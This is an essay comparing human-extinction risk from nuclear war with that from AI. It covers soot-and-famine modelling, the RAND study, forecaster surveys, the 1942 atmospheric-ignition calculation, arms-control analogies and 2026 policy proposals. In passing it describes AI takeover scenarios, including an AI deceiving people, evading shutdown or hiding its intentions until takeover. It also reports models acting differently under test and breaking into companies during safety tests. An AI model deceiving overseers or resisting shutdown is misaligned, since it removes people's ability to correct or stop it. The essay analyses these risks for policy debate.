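Most of the victims of a large nuclear war might die of hunger, far from any explosion. Burning cities would send soot into the upper atmosphere, where rain couldn't wash it out, and it would dim the sunlight for years. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) cites modelling from 2022 in which a war between India and Pakistan kills more than 2 billion people, and one between the United States and Russia kills more than 5 billion.

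For the larger war, the modellers assumed that 4,400 warheads would put 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. The explosions would kill about 360 million people. World crop production would then fall by around 90% within three or four years. If countries stopped trading food, about 5.3 billion people would have nothing to eat by the end of the second year, even if each country shared out its own food to keep as many people alive as possible. The countries in the model had 6.7 billion people in 2010, the model's baseline year, so roughly a billion would be left.

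Scientists agree that this much soot would cool the planet severely if it rose high enough, but they disagree about whether it would rise that high. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) finds that their views have mostly divided by employer. Researchers at universities and civilian agencies tend to expect drastic cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons tend to doubt it. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) concluded that uncertainty builds up at every step, from how many weapons a country would fire to how people would behave in a famine, and that nobody can yet give precise figures. The 5 billion is therefore a serious estimate with a wide margin of error, though even a small fraction of it would be the worst disaster in history.

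The RAND Corporation, a research institute that helped to develop American nuclear strategy, has studied whether AI could cause human extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, the study's leader, Michael Vermeer, says his team tested the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. The team asked whether AI could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, diseases or changes to the climate, not whether it would try.

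Vermeer and his colleagues found no plausible way for an AI to cause human extinction with nuclear weapons. People are too numerous and too spread out for an AI to kill them all, even if it fired all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, and the explosions would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. Disease was a more plausible threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could be enough to revive the species. But a combination of engineered pathogens might come close to killing everyone they reached, and the AI would then have to hunt down the communities that had isolated themselves.

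The climate scenario came closest to disproving the hypothesis. Carbon dioxide alone would not make the whole planet uninhabitable, but some industrial gases trap far more heat and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of these gases would be enough to make it uninhabitable, which is less than the weight of plastic made each year.

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI could cause human extinction only if it had that goal, controlled the necessary physical systems, could persuade or deceive people, and could keep running without them. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the study's conclusion that extinction would not be plausible "unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome".

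That conclusion conflicts with the argument from indifference. In MIRI's scenario, waste heat from the machines' factories kills people as a side effect. Vermeer's team concluded that intent was necessary partly because the AI in the climate scenario would have to hide a huge chemical industry from people who could stop it. A machine that people could no longer stop would not need to hide what it was doing, and it could kill them without intending to.

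The study is therefore most useful for judging a machine only somewhat better than human experts, in a world that people still run. It shows that such a machine would find it very hard to cause human extinction, even deliberately. It is less informative about a machine more capable than all of humanity, which might use methods that Vermeer's team did not think of. But people who rely on unknown methods should admit that their claim can't be checked in the way that the tonnage of gas can.

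### Survivors and no survivors

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a greater difference between the first two, but he thought the difference between the last two was very much greater.

The last 1% of today's 8 billion people is only 80 million, so Parfit can't have been counting present lives alone. Suppose humans last about a million years, as a typical mammal species does, and so have about 700,000 years left. If the population stays at 8 billion and people live for 80 years, 100 million people will be born each year, or 70 trillion altogether. Extinction would prevent all of those lives, but if some people survived a war, their descendants might rebuild, and most of those lives might still be possible.

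Not everyone thinks these possible people should count. Someone who is never born doesn't miss anything, and many philosophers doubt that anyone is wronged by not coming into existence. On that view, the last 80 million deaths are terrible for the same reason as the others. Even so, extinction would end projects that people alive today care about, such as their languages and sciences, and many would regret that without considering unborn descendants.

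Parfit's comparison also understates how bad a war with survivors would be if they never recovered. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think a nuclear war would probably not cause extinction directly but would leave humanity much less able to cope with the next threat. A takeover by machines might also leave survivors, perhaps most of the population, and still be permanent, because the machines could prevent any recovery. Judged by its death toll, the takeover would look milder than a nuclear war, even though people might eventually undo most of the war's damage.

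### What the forecasters say

Few people have estimated both risks on the same terms. The best attempt is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts, exchanged arguments and revised them. Ezra Karger and colleagues published the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). A catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. These are the median probabilities for the period up to 2100:

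| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear catastrophe | 4% | 8% |
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The two groups disagreed about whether AI or nuclear weapons were more likely to cause a catastrophe. But both thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction, although the experts' estimates were roughly eight times the other group's. Months of argument did little to reduce their disagreement.

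These forecasts are now old. Participants in the tournament also predicted when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters' median was 2035 and the experts' was 2030, but it happened in July 2025. This is a reason to give less weight to the superforecasters' low estimate of the risk from AI, though a forecaster can misjudge how soon AI will become capable and still be right about whether it will be dangerous.

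In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or an equally bad outcome. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins note that the percentage depended on how the question was worded. No comparable survey seems to have measured how much the events of 2026 have changed researchers' minds.

Prominent people in the field give estimates in the same range or higher. According to Axios, Hinton has estimated a 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction, and Musk has put the risk as high as 20%. In 2025 Amodei gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, gave no figure. He expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they built it without more robust alignment, and wrote that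 "most people could die" in that case.

Hubinger puts the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, an unusually short timeframe for such an estimate. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (2026) reports that he considers the risk from present models low but worries about superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve themselves. He also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

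A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year. The superforecasters' 0.38%, spread evenly over the years from 2022 to 2100, is about 0.005% a year, some 200 times less. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite an estimate that natural disasters have less than one chance in 870,000 of wiping out humanity in any year, and even the superforecasters' annual figure is more than forty times that.

### A worked comparison

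Suppose there is a 5% chance this century of a nuclear war that kills 5 billion people, and a 3% chance that AI kills all 8 billion. Multiplying each probability by the number of deaths gives the expected loss:

Nuclear war: 0.05 × 5 billion = 250 million

AI: 0.03 × 8 billion = 240 million

The 3% is the experts' figure from the tournament, and the 5% is invented. With these numbers, someone who cares only about people alive now should worry about AI and nuclear war almost equally. With the superforecasters' 0.38% instead, the expected loss from AI falls to about 30 million lives, roughly an eighth of the expected loss from nuclear war.

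The comparison changes for someone who agrees with Parfit. If a nuclear war of this size had a one-in-a-hundred chance of eventually leading to extinction, the total chance of extinction from nuclear war would be 0.05%. The 3% chance from AI would be sixty times that, and even the superforecasters' 0.38% would be more than seven times that. So two people could accept the same forecasts and still disagree about whether AI is the more serious danger.

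These sums treat the risks as separate, but AI could cause a nuclear war. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes fears that AI could give one country defences good enough to stop a nuclear counterattack. A rival that saw this coming might strike first, while its missiles could still get through. Such a war could start before anyone had built a superintelligence.

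### Whether the numbers mean anything

The chance that superintelligence would cause human extinction can't be estimated from past cases, as an insurer estimates the chance of a house fire, because nobody has observed a civilisation building it. Vermeer and his colleagues were sceptical that probabilities of extinction from AI were much use for making policy, so they studied mechanisms instead. According to Axios, people inside an AI company can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while outsiders hear it as something like the failure rate of an aircraft.

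The objection is fair, but it also applies to nuclear war. Nuclear weapons have been used in only one war, and only one side had them. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, John F. Kennedy said the odds of war had been between one in three and even. Nobody could check his figure, but the American and Soviet governments still had good reason to set up a hotline the following year. A government that refuses to estimate a risk still has to choose how much to spend on reducing it, and if it spends nothing, it is acting as though the risk were very small.

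Vermeer's advice also depends on the probability of catastrophe. He argues against shutting down AI development, saying people shouldn't forgo its benefits to avoid a "potential but highly uncertain catastrophe". That is sensible if the chance is one in ten thousand, but if it is one in ten, as Hubinger thinks, most people would want to know much more about the benefits before agreeing. Calling the catastrophe uncertain doesn't establish which figure is closer to the truth.

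Estimates of the risk run from the superforecasters' 0.38% to more than 90% at MIRI, a range wide enough to suggest that nobody has a reliable method. They still seem a reasonable basis for precautions that would be worth taking whether the risk were 1% or 20%, such as safety research and outside testing. They are a poor basis for measures that would make sense only if the risk were above 50%.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) examined where optimists and pessimists disagree about the risk of extinction from AI. They used language models to break down what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast said about AI in episodes released between 2018 and 2026, then paired each optimistic argument about extinction with each pessimistic one and looked for the claims on which the two conflicted. About 40% of the underlying conflicts were over what causes what, 26% over what will happen,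 19% over present facts and 11% over values.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, and Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and good AI systems to protect people from bad ones, much as spam filters protect them from spam. Yampolskiy thinks that systems will keep modifying themselves, and that a mistake that kills everyone leaves no chance to try again.

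The guests of one podcast are not a representative sample of experts, and people don't always state their values in an interview, though Koçak and colleagues tried to identify unstated premises. They point out that an earlier project, in which opponents argued for months, also found little moral disagreement. This is mildly encouraging, because research can in principle settle disputes about causes. But nobody should run an experiment to find out whether people could recover from losing control of a superintelligence.

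Nuclear weapons are known to work, and scientists argue about effects such as how high the soot from a nuclear war would rise. But people still disagree about whether superhuman machine intelligence can exist, and whether it would be hostile, indifferent or friendly to humans if it did.

### Setting fire to the sky

Physicists once faced a possible extinction risk that they could calculate. In the summer of 1942, Robert Oppenheimer gathered a small group at Berkeley to work out how to build an atomic bomb. Edward Teller, one of the group, suggested that the explosion might be hot enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. Fusion releases energy, which might heat the surrounding air until it fused as well, and the reaction could spread around the world. Oppenheimer thought this serious enough to travel across the country and tell his superior, Arthur Compton, in person.

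Hans Bethe, another member of the group, soon found that the fire would almost certainly go out. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller later set out the full argument in a Los Alamos report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946). A fire spreads only if it produces energy faster than it loses it. They compared the energy that fusing nitrogen could release with the energy that hot air would lose as radiation, using assumptions that exaggerated the danger. The losses were greater at every temperature they considered. Although the United States had exploded several bombs by then, they still recommended more work on the problem, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

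Compton later told the novelist Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the world had been more than about three in a million. Bethe objected that there had never been any such chance, because the calculation showed that the fire was impossible. Compton's figure still shows how much risk he was willing to accept. Hubinger's estimate of the risk from AI is more than 30,000 times as high, and Anthropic is still developing AI.

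Nobody can do an equivalent calculation for AI. The physicists knew the laws that governed the fire and could reduce the question to comparing two quantities. No known law connects how developers train a system with the goals it ends up with, and nobody has identified the quantities to compare. Some AI models can also recognise a test and might behave differently during it, a problem the physicists did not have with nitrogen. In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark nonetheless urged AI companies to calculate the probability of losing control, which he named the Compton constant. For now, any such number would mostly reflect the judgements people put into it.

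Physicists have also made serious mistakes about nuclear weapons. In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll and expected an explosion equivalent to about 6 million tonnes of TNT. It was equivalent to 15 million, because one form of lithium in the bomb produced a great deal of extra fuel. The scientists were experts working with well-tested physics, but they had wrongly assumed that this lithium would play almost no part. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, one of whose crew died. The calculation that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere had a safety margin that could absorb some mistakes, but nobody knows how large the margin is with AI.

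### Guarding warheads and guarding software

Controlling nuclear weapons mostly means restraining people, but controlling a superintelligence would also require restraining the machine. A nuclear warhead does nothing until someone decides to use it. In the United States only the president can give the order, and many warheads have electronic locks that keep them from working without a code. An AI agent, by contrast, makes many decisions of its own between one human instruction and the next, and Anthropic's models have already broken into real companies while following instructions for a test.

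According to Fox Business, Coxon wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first", because they believe that nobody else would act responsibly. Many scientists joined the atomic bomb project for a similar reason, fearing that Germany would build a bomb first. When the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned in late 1944 that Germany had given up its bomb project, he left, but almost nobody followed him, which shows that a race can continue after the original reason for it has gone.

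Inspectors can trace the materials for a nuclear bomb. A simple nuclear bomb requires tens of kilograms of highly enriched uranium or several kilograms of plutonium, and making either takes large, specialised plants. This has helped limit the number of nuclear-armed countries to nine, although President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there could be 15 to 25 by the 1970s. Training a frontier AI system also requires rare chips and large data centres, which are hard to hide.

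A finished AI system is a file, so unlike a warhead, it can be copied. A thief can run as many copies as there are computers to run them, and the owner may not notice the theft. Some companies publish their models for anyone to download, and no inspector can then collect all the copies. The computing power needed to reach a given level of ability also keeps falling as methods improve, while the uranium needed for a bomb changes much less. A limit on uranium is therefore likely to stay effective for longer than a limit on computing power.

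Nuclear deterrence works, as far as it does, because each country's leaders expect that attacking would get their own people killed. Whether anything similar could work for AI depends on which of three views described by Amadori and colleagues is right. On the dominance view, the first country to build superintelligence controls it and can disarm everyone else with little loss to itself. Deterrence then fails because the other countries can't retaliate. On the extinction view, nobody controls the machine, and the people of the country that wins the race die with everyone else. On the replacement view, AI takes over much human work without overturning the world order, and the nuclear comparison hardly applies.

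The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 but did not use it to gain permanent control of the world. This should make people cautious about the dominance view. Its defenders could answer that a few dozen bombs were not enough to disarm the Soviet Union, and that an AI able to improve itself might keep its lead.

The extinction view has a closer nuclear parallel in an argument the astronomer Carl Sagan made in the 1980s. Sagan reasoned that even if an American first strike destroyed every Soviet missile, the smoke from burning Soviet cities could ruin American harvests too. Ross reports that researchers now call this self-assured destruction. If leaders believed that a superintelligence would destroy their own country too, each would have a selfish reason not to build one, even without any threat from a rival. But the argument only deters leaders who believe it.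 Sagan's opponents said the climate science was too uncertain, and a government that wants superintelligence can say the same about alignment.

AI's civilian benefits make it harder to restrict than nuclear weapons. Nuclear power is useful too, but most reactors run on uranium enriched to about 3–5%, while weapons usually need about 90%, so inspectors can allow reactor fuel and forbid weapons-grade uranium. Nobody has found a similar dividing line for AI. A system that can design a vaccine has much of the knowledge needed to design a pathogen, and the planning ability that makes an agent useful to a company could also help it resist shutdown.

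The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki also showed everyone what nuclear weapons do, and later scares such as the Cuban crisis led to hotlines and treaties. AI has produced lesser warnings, including the break-ins during safety tests, but people can interpret them as early problems that will be fixed. An AI disaster that killed thousands would probably change many minds. But a system clever enough to take over might also be clever enough to avoid giving a warning, in which case the first unmistakable event would be the takeover itself, when it would be too late to respond.

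### The proposals of 2026

In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 AI company employees asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Such tools are the part of arms control that AI most obviously lacks. Treaties limiting nuclear tests became practical partly because seismometers can detect an underground explosion from another continent. Nobody can detect a training run from abroad this way, so countries would need some other way to check on each other, such as meters on chips or inspectors in data centres. The nuclear comparison supports developing these tools early, because a country that wanted to slow down could not safely do so without them.

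The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and AI companies signed in September, is much weaker than nuclear controls. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026). The commitments are voluntary, and an auditor hired by a company may want to be hired again, whereas international nuclear inspectors work for a UN-linked agency rather than the plants they inspect. If AI were as dangerous as nuclear weapons, few people would think the accord was enough, though it may be a useful start.

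The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, comes closest to treating superintelligent AI like a nuclear weapon. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026). The main difficulty is that the law has to define a level of ability that nobody has reached, rather than an object, as a ban on nuclear weapons can. A definition broad enough to cover the precursors may also cover products that people use every day, as Reason's headline suggests. An American law also wouldn't bind other countries, and even the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which nearly every country has joined, hasn't stopped North Korea from building nuclear weapons.

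Amodei's proposal falls between the voluntary accord and the ban. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called for compulsory risk assessments, government power to block dangerous training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Anthropic can afford lawyers and risk assessors that a new competitor can't, and if every company has to wait the same number of days, the leading company may keep its lead.

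Even if the charge is true, the rules could still make people safer. The United States and the Soviet Union largely drafted the non-proliferation treaty, which let them and three other countries keep nuclear weapons while the remaining members promised never to get any. Many of those members have resented this ever since, and in 2017 a large group of them passed a treaty to ban nuclear weapons. But even these countries are probably safer with nine nuclear powers than they would have been with 25. A better test of Amodei's plan is whether it would constrain Anthropic when that was expensive, for instance by letting a regulator with no stake in the company block a training run that Anthropic wanted to start.
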